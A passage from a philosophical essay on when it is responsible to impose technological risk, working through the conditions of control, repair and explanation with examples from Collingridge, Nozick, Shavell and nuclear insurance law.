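Finally, control has to outlast the people who first had it. Hayenhjelm thinks regulations, institutions and procedures for appointing successors can extend control across generations, so long-lasting effects are not a problem in themselves. She worries instead about a task that grows faster than people's capacity to handle it. Some decisions are easy to make while little is known but very hard to manage later, and it may be unfair to leave our successors a much larger task than we took on.

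Control fails if any one of these is missing. Excellent monitoring is no use to people who can't stop what they are watching.

Control is also often shared. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case in which three people, unaware of each other, each pour some of a substance into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it, so none of the three could have saved the lake by holding back alone. All three still seem responsible. Van de Poel and Sand suggest it may be enough that each person's act would have made a difference in some possible situation, though they accept that this test may be too weak. It is certainly too weak for the control condition, which is about whether anyone can actually protect the lake. If a company knows that others are releasing the same substance, it can't claim control just because it could shut its own factory, since someone has to be able to limit the total amount released.

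### Predicting and correcting

An engineer can try to control a machine by working out in advance how it will behave, or by watching it in use and correcting it. Schiaffonati (2015), in *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing*, calls these a priori and a posteriori control. In a traditional laboratory experiment, the researcher fixes the relevant factors beforehand. With a posteriori control, the engineer gains some of the control only after people start using the machine in its real surroundings.

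Schiaffonati's example is a robot that has to navigate around obstacles its designers didn't model. They may have taught it to avoid objects with straight sides, but it is very hard to predict what it will do when it meets a round one. Its wheels may also slip on an unfamiliar floor. She argues that the researchers still have some control because they choose what to investigate, organise the robot's behaviour for the trial, measure how well it does, and analyse and generalise from the results.

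These are mostly ways of controlling an inquiry, though, and studying a robot carefully doesn't by itself prevent it from running someone over. To satisfy the control condition, the researchers also need a way to stop the robot in time.

Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, explains why correction is harder outside the laboratory, in systems such as electricity grids and public transport that depend on laws, organisations and staff as well as hardware. In an ordinary experiment, the experimenter intervenes in the system from outside, but nobody is outside an electricity grid in this way. Its operators are part of it, and may go on strike or depart from a protocol they think it would be wrong to follow. Different groups also disagree about what the system is for, and try to change it from within. The whole system may behave in ways that nobody could produce or prevent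 by controlling its parts, and people often cite large blackouts as examples.

Kroes points out that even when people can stop, they can't always restore what was there before. An engineer who tests how much load a beam can bear before it buckles can end the test, but the beam stays bent. People can also lose the ability to stop, because the unexpected behaviour may disable the mechanisms they were relying on, and he mentions the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster. A means of stopping should therefore depend as little as possible on the thing it is supposed to stop.

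Kroes concludes that "control" and "intervention" lose their standard meaning in such systems. People can still steer them, just as a ship's captain can change course while on board and dependent on a crew who may disobey. But anyone who claims to have control should expect only partial cooperation. Kroes also notes a problem with making corrections along the way. If people keep redesigning a system while they study it, it becomes unclear which findings apply to which version.

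### Collingridge's dilemma

When we can't predict a technology's effects, waiting to correct them often fails too. David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). TU Delft's *Managing Uncertainty and Ignorance* quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

Collingridge's example is the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution on today's scale or the trouble with lead in petrol. Now that the harms are obvious, the car is hard to change.

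A technology becomes harder to change for two reasons. First, technologies come to depend on each other, so changing one means changing many. Replacing the car, for example, would also mean dealing with roads, petrol stations and suburbs. Second, as Parson emphasises, a successful technology creates groups with an interest in keeping it. Its makers, workers and users may all oppose controls they would hardly have noticed at the start.

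Taken strictly, the dilemma would make the control condition almost impossible to satisfy, because people would never have the knowledge and the power they needed at the same time. Parson thinks experience since the 1970s refutes this extreme version. A new technology can cause harm in a familiar way, so we may know what to look for even when the machine is new. For example, known chemistry still applies to smoke from a new kind of engine. He also argues that strong control can make up for poor knowledge. In civil aviation and nuclear power, serious accidents are rare and hard to analyse, but technically competent organisations run a limited number of facilities with several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle.

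Some of the successes Parson cites were slow. People put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone began to clean them up. Parson admits that catching up like this counts as success only if nature does not collapse in the meantime. The hardest cases have been those in which people first had to discover how the harm came about, as with CFCs and the ozone layer. The dilemma is therefore worst for the harms that are hardest to imagine, and much milder for new versions of familiar harms.

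### Starting small

One reply to the dilemma is to introduce a technology in stages. A company might sell a product in one town, watch what happens, and expand only if the results are good. The company then learns something about the effects while there is still little to undo.

A small first stage of a rollout can miss a rare harm. Suppose a drug kills one user in 10,000 and the company first gives it to 1,000 people. The chance that at least one of them dies from it is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 9.5 percent, and doctors would still have to link a death to the drug. A short stage can also miss harms that take years to appear. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after someone has breathed in asbestos, so a two-year trial would probably have looked reassuring. Other harms appear only when a technology is widely used. A few thousand refrigerators would not have made a measurable hole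 in the ozone layer, and a few cars don't cover a city in smog.

Each successful stage also brings in more investors and customers who want the next one. People who have committed to a project tend to look for ways to defend what they did, so it is better to decide at T1 which results would end the project, and to give the decision to someone who doesn't profit from continuing.

### Designs that are easy to change

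Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct. By his definition, people can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, and correct it before it does much damage. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes several of his methods. Societies should keep a range of technologies available instead of relying on one, and choose technologies that still work tolerably when people make mistakes. A system made up of many small units leaves more options open than one with a few huge, specialised plants. If one of a hundred small power stations is faulty, its operator can shut it down while the others keep supplying electricity. This helps less if all hundred are the same model and share the fault.

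Designers need some foresight to know what should be adjustable, as De Jong (2025) points out in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, so flexible design still depends on the prediction it was supposed to avoid. In practice, flexibility often amounts to a review every few years. Some dangers also come from what the technology is for. A large quantum computer might break the codes that now protect communications, and making the computer more adaptable would not remove that risk.

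Laws can also be flexible. Parson proposes that regulators act earlier, on weaker evidence, with the power to tighten or loosen the rules as they learn more. He would give technical bodies more authority to decide what the rules cover. He acknowledges that this raises problems of accountability and democratic legitimacy, and questions about how companies could challenge decisions.

Flexibility costs money too, and Croy thinks Collingridge never showed that it was worth the price. Mistakes are inevitable, but they might be rare or trivial. In 1908, nobody could have said what it would cost to monitor air pollution, or how much damage that would prevent. Croy concludes that we need some ability to predict before we can decide how much flexibility to pay for. When we know very little, he recommends developing several alternatives and making sure some are easy to correct.

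### What it is worth to be able to stop

We can calculate when a staged launch is worthwhile. Suppose a new product has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous. Launching it everywhere at once produces a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 600 if it is not, so the expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30.

A staged launch takes longer, so a safe product brings in only 90. If the product is dangerous and the company finds out during the first stage, it stops and the loss is only 20. If it doesn't find out, it goes ahead and the loss is 600 as before. Let d be the chance of detecting a danger that is really there. The expected value is then

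0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × [20d + 600(1 − d)] = 21 + 58d.

| Chance of detecting the danger | Value of staged launch | Difference from launching at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | +49 |
| 0.5 | 50 | +20 |
| about 0.16 | 30 | 0 |
| 0 | 21 | −9 |

In the one case in ten where the product is dangerous, being able to stop saves 580 if the company notices the danger. If the probability of noticing is d, that is worth 58d on average. The delay loses 10 in the other nine cases, or 9 on average. Staging is therefore worth it only if d is above 9/58, or about 0.16. The drug trial with 1,000 people would fall short of that, since it had only a 9.5 percent chance of producing even one death.

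Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open "option value". In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions such as whether to develop a wild valley, where development can be postponed but not undone. If we expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, we have a reason to wait even if we don't mind taking risks. In the same year, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain results with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. The company would make this mistake if it ignored its chance to learn from the first stage. It would then value the staged launch at 21 and choose to launch everywhere at once, valued at 30.

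The calculation partly answers Croy, because a rough estimate may be enough to make the choice. If the company is sure to detect the danger, staging is better than launching at once whenever the probability of danger is above about 1.7 percent. At the original probability of 10 percent, staging would still be better if the delay cut the gain from 100 to 36. But Croy is right that some estimate is necessary. If the probability of danger were only 1 percent, launching at once would be worth 93 and staging about 89, even with certain detection.

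The calculation also assumes that every gain and loss can be measured on one scale. The gain might be the company's profit, and the loss might be the deaths of people who never bought the product. Adding them together assumes that enough profit could make up for the deaths. If nothing could, the figure of 600 and the expected value are meaningless. The company can still see that staging lowers the chance of the deaths, but it can't use the calculation to decide whether to launch at all.

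Even if the scale is sound, option value and the control condition can favour different choices. Suppose the company has no chance of detecting the danger. Launching at once is then worth 30, staging 21 and doing nothing 0, so maximising expected value means launching at once. The control condition counts against both kinds of launch, because nobody would know when to stop. In terms of option value, control is worth having when it is effective and sacrifices little expected value, whereas Hayenhjelm makes it a condition of acting responsibly.

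### Is control an illusion?

Benjamin Hale and Kenneth Shockley doubt that anyone can manage a society by calculating risks. In *Risk Mismanagement*, a chapter in the collection edited by Placani and Broadhead, they argue that models of risk treat people like marbles rolling along a track, while real people respond to what the models predict. Suppose a government reopens schools because few people have COVID. Parents and children then change what they do, which changes the infection rate and makes the assessment behind the decision out of date. Attempts to reduce one risk can also create another, as when countries built nuclear power stations to secure their energy supply and then faced the risk of meltdowns.

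Hale and Shockley accept that models can help people understand the pressures at work, but they say that using models as manuals for steering a population is bound to fail. That claim is too strong. People's reactions sometimes make a system more stable. For example, if people hear that infections are rising and stay at home, infections may fall. A forecast can also be wrong in detail but still good enough to show that a hospital needs more beds.

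Their argument weakens the case for control by prediction more than the case for control by correction. They call for a more agile process that responds to circumstances, and for institutions in which people reason with each other instead of trying to manipulate each other. Both fit the control condition quite well. But people react to corrections too. A company that plans to stop a harm by telling millions of users to change their habits has much less control than one that can switch off a machine. A company relying on its users in this way should find out beforehand how they are likely to respond, and it may learn more by asking them than by modelling them.

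### Taking responsibility for what one can't yet control

Van de Poel and Sand raise a different difficulty, which is that we often admire people who take responsibility for things beyond their control. They imagine a woman worried about traffic in her neighbourhood. She can't install traffic lights or lower the speed limit, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for making the streets safe. But she may take on that responsibility, and organise her neighbours or run for the city council to get the power she needs. They think this is reasonable if she has good reason to believe she can learn what would work and gain enough control to do it.

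The control condition applies only to people who impose a risk, so this case doesn't count against it. The case would count against a broader rule that people should never take responsibility without control. The woman didn't create the dangerous traffic, and the streets are no worse if she fails. If a company releases a product it can't recall and promises to work out later how to recall it, other people are harmed if it fails, so her excuse doesn't apply to the company.

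Still, the example shows that control doesn't have to be complete from the start. A company may begin a small trial before it has a national recall system, if it has good reason to expect the system to be ready before it sells the product nationally. At each stage, it needs enough control for the risk it is imposing. Hoping to invent the missing controls later isn't a good reason to expand.

The example is also a better model for people who inherit a risk. Officials who find at T2 that their predecessors allowed something dangerous may have very little control over it, but they would be wrong to refuse responsibility for that reason. Van de Poel and Sand think that taking on a new responsibility can even be a duty, depending on how serious and urgent the problem is, whether someone is unusually able to help, and how closely they are connected with it. Efforts to gain control can themselves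 be dangerous. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to limit global warming, might let people take more responsibility for a problem they caused, but it might also introduce risks that nobody can control. Anyone who tries it is imposing a risk, so they also have to meet the control condition.

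## The repair condition: being able to put things right

The repair condition allows people to impose a risk only if they could reverse, repair or compensate for the harm it might cause, or replace what was lost. This matters even when a company watches its product closely and withdraws it at the first sign of trouble, because the product may already have hurt people. To meet the condition, people have to work out beforehand what they might damage and how badly, and make sure they could put it right.

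### Four ways of putting things right

Reversing a harm means going back to how things were. If a council closes a street to cars and then finds that ambulances are arriving late, it can reopen the street. Repairing means mending the damaged thing itself, as a surgeon mends a broken leg. Replacing means supplying an equivalent, such as a new bicycle for one that a lorry has crushed. When none of this is possible, people can sometimes compensate by giving something different that is good enough to balance the loss. A violinist who loses a finger can't have it back, but money for retraining might lead her to another career she values.

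Hayenhjelm presents these as fallbacks, each for use when the ones before it fail. The difference between replacing and compensating depends on the purpose the lost thing served. As Hayenhjelm explains in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks* (2019), Goodin thinks we should ideally give people an equally good means to the same end or, failing that, the means to some other end that leaves them as well off.

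How to put a loss right depends largely on what the thing meant to its owner. Hayenhjelm imagines a broken cup that was somebody's only keepsake from a grandfather. The cup is easy to replace, but making up for the lost keepsake takes more thought, for instance by finding something else that belonged to him.

The repair condition doesn't require anyone to restore the past exactly. Strictly speaking, that is impossible, since reopening the street doesn't give the patients in those ambulances their lost minutes back. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, discusses the objection that all processes are in a certain sense irreversible, which threatens to make the word "irreversible" useless. The repair condition can survive this objection because it depends on whether something important is still missing after people have done all they can. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*,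 similarly counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if what can be done is not enough. Deciding what is enough takes moral judgement as well as technical knowledge.

Hayenhjelm calls the loss of something valuable a "genuine loss" if nobody can repair, replace or compensate for it. She thinks people who risk such a loss cannot be acting responsibly unless they have solid grounds for an exception, and that an apology or an admission of blame would not make up for it.

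A court award is no evidence that money balances the loss. Fell and Field argue in *The Actual Loss Illusion* that damages never really make up for the loss a claimant actually suffered, though lawyers usually say they do. Courts put a figure on blindness or the death of a child because they have to award something.

### Kinds of things, and the limits of what we can rebuild

Hayenhjelm introduced genuine losses in an earlier paper, *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* (2018). She wanted a principle strict enough to rule out the large risks that have led to catastrophes, but not so strict that it would halt desirable progress. She also wanted firmer moral grounds for it than precaution alone. She suggests two principles:

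1. **Kinds:** it is wrong to risk a harm that is irreparable in principle, because it would permanently destroy a kind of thing, as a kind.
2. **Capacity:** it is wrong to risk a harm that is reparable but not compensable, if the harm would exceed what people could realistically repair.

The repair condition is appealing partly because we can often apply it without knowing any probabilities. We need to know what could be lost and whether anyone could rebuild it, and we may know both even when we can't say how likely the loss is.

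An ordinary traffic death kills someone irreplaceable, but humanity goes on, so the kinds principle doesn't forbid driving. The capacity principle doesn't forbid it either, because it covers only harms that people could in principle repair. Hayenhjelm needs both principles to permit driving, but they do so only because neither covers individual deaths. Another rule has to cover killing, because on a literal reading these two would permit even a million deaths, unless the deaths also destroyed something else, such as a people or its language.

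The kinds principle fits an extinct species much better. Hunters could shoot a great many passenger pigeons and leave enough to breed, but once the last one died in 1914, the species could not recover. The principle still needs some refining. It should cover only valuable kinds, since the smallpox virus was a kind too and hardly anyone regrets its eradication. Someone must also decide how finely to divide kinds, because the principle would stop a lot of ordinary building if every local variety of beetle counted. And "irreparable in principle" is a lenient test, since a developer could argue that scientists might one day recreate the beetle from stored DNA. It would be safer to treat a loss as irreparable until someone can actually undo it.

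The capacity principle applies to a destroyed town. After German forces destroyed Warsaw's old town in 1944, Poles rebuilt it, guided partly by eighteenth-century paintings of its streets. So people can repair a town, or at least its buildings. But money alone can't compensate for the loss of a town, because residents who each take a cheque and move to a different city no longer have one. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet authorities evacuated the nearly 50,000 inhabitants of Pripyat and built a new town, Slavutych, for the power station's workers. A large state could do that for one town, but it could not have replaced fifty at the same time.

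The capacity to repair damage also depends on what others are doing. Ten companies may each be able to rebuild a town after an accident, but if they all rely on the same builders, and one storm could cause all ten accidents, none can count on its own plan.

### Nozick's proposal: pay afterwards instead of asking first

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, his 1974 defence of individual rights and a minimal state, Robert Nozick considers whether a risk is permissible if whoever imposes it can compensate everyone it might harm. People have rights against harm, but it is often impossible to ask everyone who might be harmed for consent. His solution is usually summarised as saying that we may impose a risk without consent if we commit beforehand to compensating the victims fully.

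For Nozick, victims are fully compensated if they end up no worse off than if the act had never happened. Economists put this in terms of indifference. Suppose a falling crane crushes a man's greenhouse. If he would be just as content with £3,000 and no greenhouse as with the greenhouse and no payment, then £3,000 compensates him fully. Nozick assumes that victims take reasonable steps to limit their losses, so the man can't also claim for furniture that was ruined because he left it out in the rain afterwards.

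Nozick's view is more cautious than the usual summary of it. He lists three ways to treat a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the people actually harmed are compensated, or allow it if everyone exposed to the risk is compensated. He doesn't choose one for all cases, and he gives two strong reasons against letting people do whatever they like as long as they pay compensation.

One reason is that people can fear a harm even when they know they would be compensated for it. A man who hears that someone broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think it was a good bargain. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000," he will spend the month afraid. The payment goes only to those who are hurt, so people who were frightened but escaped injury get nothing.

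The other reason is that full compensation gives all the profit to the person who imposes the harm. Suppose a factory owner would pay up to $10,000 for permission to make noise at night, and a neighbour would accept $2,000. If they bargained, they would probably settle somewhere in between. If the owner makes the noise first and compensates the neighbour later, she gets $2,000 and the owner keeps the other $8,000.

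Nozick therefore looks for permissible cases only among acts that don't cause this sort of fear and for which getting consent first would be impossible or very expensive. He admits he hasn't found a precise rule for them. Many new technologies seem to meet both conditions, since nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, and people don't fear a danger they have never heard of.

### Where the argument fails

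Hayenhjelm sets out the reasoning behind the proposal as an argument about a person X, whom Y may harm:

1. X is indifferent between suffering no harm and being harmed and compensated.
2. If so, X doesn't mind being harmed and compensated.
3. So X doesn't mind it.
4. If X doesn't mind it, it is permissible.
5. So Y may harm X, provided that Y compensates X fully.

Y can rarely know that premise 1 is true, because the premise compares two situations, only one of which will happen, and Y has to compare them before either does. In practice, someone estimates what an average person would accept, often using a narrow measure such as market price. But people may prefer what they have because they already have it, even when the alternative is as good on every other measure.

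Nozick's example of the broken arm casts doubt on premise 2. The man may agree that the injury and the money together leave him no worse off and still mind the injury very much. Nozick remarks that people fear parts of a package, whatever they think of the whole.

Hayenhjelm considers premise 4 the weakest, because having a preference is different from giving consent. She imagines a voter who has read one candidate's policies but not yet the other's. The voter currently prefers the first candidate, but nobody may cast her vote for her on that basis, because she is entitled to decide when she knows enough to choose. We can sometimes borrow a partner's umbrella because they "wouldn't mind", since they have gladly lent us things before. A company has no such history with strangers who live downwind of its chimney.

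The philosopher Peter Railton objected to Nozick on similar grounds, arguing that paying people afterwards overrides their right to decide certain matters for themselves. Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, also argues more broadly that theories of natural rights in the tradition of John Locke forbid far too much when applied to pollution, but may be too lax about unwanted risks that never lead to damage. Paying only those who are harmed is too lax in this way, because people who are recklessly endangered but escape harm have no claim.

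Even if Y could satisfy all the premises, the conclusion would leave out part of what is wrong with harming people. In Hayenhjelm's example, Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle. A new bicycle makes up for the loss, which Anderson could have suffered without a theft, but not for the violation of his rights. The difference between the loss and the violation is easiest to see when the victim gains overall. If someone is poor enough, food and shelter might leave them better off despite almost any mistreatment. By the test of indifference, their exploiter would then owe them nothing more.

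If morality requires only that we pay for the harm we do, the payment becomes a fee for harming people, or in Railton's words, "a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". A bully could hurt the same person every week and pay each time. Hayenhjelm adds that the fee may fall, because people who are repeatedly mistreated can come to doubt their own worth and accept less.

These objections are stronger against theft and bullying than against accidents. A careful driver who injures a pedestrian hasn't shown contempt for her rights, and paying her medical bills doesn't look like buying permission to hit her. Goodin's *Theories of compensation* (1991) allows for such differences by treating some policies as permissible without compensation, some only with it, and some not even then. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as a necessary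 part of the justification for useful but risky activities, though contractualists debate what the victims are owed. The repair condition needs compensation only to be necessary, not sufficient. A company that can't compensate its victims fails the condition, but one that can must still meet the other conditions.

### What compensation can do afterwards

Hayenhjelm denies that payment can license a wrong, but she thinks compensation can sometimes put right one that has already happened. Her argument starts from the idea that wrongful acts express a message. Violating someone's rights expresses that they matter less than they do. Compensation can right the wrong if it conveys the opposite clearly enough to replace that message.

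She compares two cases. The Bullingdon Club, a dining club for rich students, was notorious for wrecking restaurants and paying generously for the damage. Since the members did it year after year, nobody could take the money as a sign of regret. In the other case, a child breaks an antique gramophone they knew they shouldn't touch, and offers the owner their whole seashell collection. The shells don't cover the damage, but they show that the child is sorry and wishes it had never happened.

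Someone who apologises normally admits that the act took place, that it was wrong and that they were responsible for it. They also express regret and an intention not to do it again. By paying, the Bullingdon members admit responsibility but express no regret and no intention to stop. For Hayenhjelm, a gesture succeeds if an informed person would see it as apologetic enough to deserve forgiveness. She doesn't require the victim to actually forgive, because some people never do and others forgive far too easily. Generosity, effort and an understanding of what the victim lost can all help a gesture succeed.

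Making amends can't justify a risk beforehand, because a company can't sincerely regret a decision it is about to make, or promise not to repeat something it plans to do every day. At that stage it can offer only money, without an apology. The money may still persuade people to accept a risk, or make the burdens fairer, as when the neighbours of a nuclear power station receive something extra because they are more exposed than other users of its electricity. But if imposing the risk would violate people's rights, an offer to pay them later doesn't change that.

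Her account of moral repair works better for gramophones than for poisoned rivers. People who have lost their drinking water need water, even if the company makes a moving gesture. The repair condition therefore requires both material help and moral repair, and insurance can support the first while weakening the second. It makes victims far more likely to be paid, but it also lets the company compensate them without thinking about them. Some philosophers therefore argue that insured compensation requires too little of the company to count as making amends. One solution is for the insurer to pay the bills while the company does what only it can do, such as admitting the mistake and changing the product.

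### Owing repair without being at fault

Adams (2014) argues in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that people can owe repair even when they have done nothing wrong and have nothing to apologise for. In an example he borrows from Honoré, a driver hits a pedestrian who is entirely at fault for darting into the road. The driver must stop, call an ambulance and help until it arrives. A bystander should help too, but the driver's duty is stronger. Adams explains the driver's duty as an extension of the duty he already had to protect other people from his driving.

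Adams says that people "own" the risks they choose to run, so they also own any bad outcome that results. This is part of what makes our freedom tolerable to others. We let people drive, build and manufacture largely as they see fit, and in return they take on some of the burden when things go wrong.

He makes a further point about employers that also applies to new machines. Everyone is careless at times, and usually this does little harm. If a factory's equipment can turn a moment of carelessness into a lost hand, the employer's project has made an ordinary mistake much more harmful. It is therefore fair that the employer should pay for the injury, even if the slip was entirely the worker's fault.

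Adams is uneasy, though, about Honoré's comparison of choices to bets, because forcing people to make very large bets can be unjust even at fair odds. That is a reason to spread the cost of repair, so that one unlucky accident doesn't ruin someone who did nothing wrong.

Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, points out that the cost doesn't disappear if the person who caused the harm doesn't pay it. Suppose someone lights a bonfire with all the usual precautions, and a freak gust of wind sets fire to the neighbour's shed. Either the person who lit the fire pays or the neighbour does, and the first seems fairer.

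Zellentin also warns that even if a rule making people pay for blameless accidents may benefit everyone, it is unfair to apply it to people who acted before it existed. She thinks causing harm can sometimes be enough to create a duty to repair it, but she recommends settling the rules in advance so that they leave room for innovation without abandoning the people it harms.

### Why the money has to exist beforehand

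A duty to repair is worth little if the person who has it can't pay. Workers can protect themselves to some extent by demanding higher wages for dangerous jobs, which gives their employer a reason to make the work safer, and customers can pay more for a safer tool. But as *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* observes, no such adjustment happens automatically when an accident affects third parties. People who live near a chemical plant usually have to rely on being able to sue its owner afterwards.

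Suing can't fully compensate victims if the harm is more than the company can pay for. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem", using the legal term for someone too poor to be worth suing. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $50 billion of harm, and a $100 million safeguard would remove the risk. The expected harm is 0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But the firm can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected liability is only 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million. If it cares only about its own money, it won't spend $100 million to save $10 million. If the accident happens, the firm goes bankrupt and its victims bear at least $49 billion of the loss.

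Liability insurance changes the firm's calculation if the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected payout, and drops it when the firm installs the safeguard. Ignoring the effect of the premium on the firm's assets, the result depends on how much money would be available to victims:

| Money available to victims | Firm's expected cost without the safeguard | Does the safeguard save the firm money? |
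|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (the firm's own assets) | $10 million | No |
| $6 billion (assets plus $5 billion of insurance) | $60 million | No |
| $10 billion (assets plus $9 billion of insurance) | $100 million | It breaks even |
| $50 billion (assets plus $49 billion of insurance) | $500 million | Yes |

The firm won't buy that insurance by choice, because most of the premium would pay for harm it could otherwise leave its victims to bear. So the law has to require it. Even a requirement of $5 billion in cover would be too low, because the firm would still be better off without the safeguard.

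### Compulsory insurance and nuclear pools

Motor insurance is the most familiar example. In the European Union, a driver's policy must cover at least €6.45 million per accident for injuries, or €1.3 million per injured person. California doubled its minimum in 2025, but only to $30,000 per injured person and $60,000 per accident, which would cover only a small part of a lifetime of care for someone with a broken spine. Both laws require drivers to have insurance, but a driver with the Californian minimum is much further from meeting the repair condition.

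Compulsory insurance can also make firms less careful. If the insurer can't tell whether a firm has installed the safeguard, it will charge the same premium either way. The firm then has even less reason to install it than it had without insurance, because the insurer will pay for the accident. Insurers therefore need to be able to check whether the safeguard is in place.

Nuclear accidents can cost more than any one company or insurer could pay, so the United States makes reactor owners share the cost. Since 2024, each nuclear site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With around 95 reactors, the total is roughly $16 billion. This also gives each owner a financial interest in the safety of the others' reactors.

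A bad accident could cost several times that amount. In 2023, the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 23.4 trillion yen, including 9.2 trillion (more than $60 billion) for compensation. Japanese law set no limit on what the plant's operator, TEPCO, had to pay, but TEPCO couldn't pay the full cost of compensation, and the state had to set up a fund to keep the payments going. American law limits the industry's liability and leaves Congress to decide what to do about costs beyond the pool. In both countries, the public is in effect the insurer for the worst accidents. That may be acceptable if the public has agreed to it and gets the electricity, but then the company shouldn't claim to have met the repair condition by itself.

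New technologies are harder to insure because insurers set premiums from past claims. Sine (2019), in *How Should Gene Editing Be Managed by Risk Managers?*, notes that little claims data exists for gene editing, and advises health care organisations to rely on traditional ways of reducing risk until the frequency and size of claims are better known. Insurers of advanced AI face a similar shortage of data. If an insurer refuses to cover a product, that doesn't prove the product is dangerous, but the company has to fund repairs another way or start with a trial small enough that it can pay for them out of its own assets.

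### Does the condition favour the rich?

If people may impose only the harms they can afford to repair, the condition seems to give rich people and companies more freedom than poor ones. Nozick recognized this problem. Some people have neither the savings nor the insurance to compensate a victim. A society that banned them from every risky activity would not be very free, but if it doesn't ban them, other people have to bear the losses when those activities cause harm.

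He suggests that those who become safer should sometimes compensate those they restrict. A man with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If the rest of us forbid him to drive in a society where almost everyone depends on a car, we should help pay for his taxis. We don't owe the same to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on strangers, or to a factory owner who wants to use a cheap but dangerous process. The idea extends to insurance. A poor driver needs to afford only the premium, which is much less than the cost of an accident, and the public can subsidise it where driving is a necessity.

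The repair condition is often harder for the rich to meet than it looks, because they tend to take larger risks. A villager burning garden waste can probably rebuild a neighbour's fence if the fire destroys it, but the firm in Shavell's problem could pay for only a fiftieth of the harm it might cause, even if it spent everything it owned. Money also cannot repair a genuine loss, such as the extinction of a bird species.

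A more serious unfairness to victims is that injuring a poor person costs less than injuring a rich one, because courts often base compensation partly on lost earnings. A company that considered only these costs would build its most dangerous plant in the poorest town. Requiring full compensation doesn't prevent this, because the test compares victims only with how they would otherwise have been. The company would have to justify its choice to the town's residents, and it would be shameful to tell them it chose their town because their injuries cost less to compensate.

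### Does it forbid everything that might kill someone?

The opposite worry is that the condition allows almost nothing. Nobody can repair a death, and nearly every activity carries some chance of causing one. If any chance of irreparable harm is enough to rule out an activity, the problem of paralysis returns.

Nozick calls death the hardest case and offers a partial solution. Suppose the law requires a payment of €5 million to the estate of anyone killed by a certain activity. A person who faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed could sell the right to that payment now, for up to €50 (€5,000,000 ÷ 100,000), and spend the money while alive. Everyone exposed to the risk would get something for it. But Nozick admits that the person who dies would not be fully compensated, so the scheme pays people for the risk of death without repairing the death itself.

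Hayenhjelm could reply that people need to prepare only for reasonably relevant outcomes, and that one driver's chance of killing someone on the way to work is too small to count. That may excuse the driver, but it can't excuse the people who plan the road system. Around 20,000 people die on the European Union's roads each year, so the planners know there will be deaths, even if they don't know who will die.

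A better defence of driving is that nearly everyone gains from being allowed to do it. Nozick discusses a proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death because each wants the same freedom. This is roughly fair among adults who all use the roads. As Nozick notes, it is less fair to children, some of whom die before they get to drive. The argument is also weaker for a new technology that benefits its makers and customers while endangering people who never use it.

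The repair condition can't settle by itself when a risk of individual deaths is acceptable. It would be absurd for it to forbid every such risk, but ignoring them would leave out the worst thing that most technologies do to people. On the most reasonable reading, it forbids risking losses on the scale of a species or a people, and otherwise requires those who impose a risk of death to be able to repair the damage a death leaves behind. A carmaker can't bring back a pedestrian, but it can support her children and redesign the bumper that killed her. It also owes her family a reason for exposing her to the danger.

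## The explanation condition: having an answer for those affected

The explanation condition requires people to impose only risks for which they could give those affected an acceptable answer. Paying for the damage isn't enough, because a company may cover every medical bill and still have no acceptable answer for a man who asks why it put him in danger. Hayenhjelm wants people to act on reasons that would "speak" to those affected. Anyone imposing a risk therefore has to work out beforehand who those people are, and which of their interests, rights and values matter most.

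### Justifications and excuses

In *The Mark of Responsibility*, the legal philosopher John Gardner takes responsibility to be what the word suggests, an ability to respond. He thinks there are two ways to explain an action rationally. People justify an action by claiming that the reasons against it did not defeat all the reasons for it, and that they acted on one of the undefeated reasons. They excuse it by admitting that they lacked adequate reasons for the action, but claiming that they had adequate reasons for the belief or emotion behind it. Gardner imagines someone who strays onto the set of an action film, thinks he is under attack and injures somebody. He has no justification for the injury, but he has an excuse, because anyone might have been frightened.

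Hayenhjelm accepts an excuse where a justification fails, but nobody can plan to rely on an excuse, because excuses are for reasonable mistakes that come to light later. A company that knows at T1 that its tests are inadequate can't say at T3 that it reasonably believed they were good enough. The condition therefore in effect requires people to have a justification when they make the decision.

Gardner adds that people have to be able to state later the reasons they had when they acted, without inventing better ones. This is another reason to keep a written record from T1, since a board without minutes may have had good reasons for a decision but be unable to give them ten years later.

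Having to answer is different from being to blame. Antony Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, calls the first responsibility and the second liability. If I reasonably take a risk of damaging your property and do damage it, I have to answer for the damage as well as for taking the risk. If my answer is good, I escape blame. I may still owe you an apology, since on Duff's view people can apologise without admitting fault.

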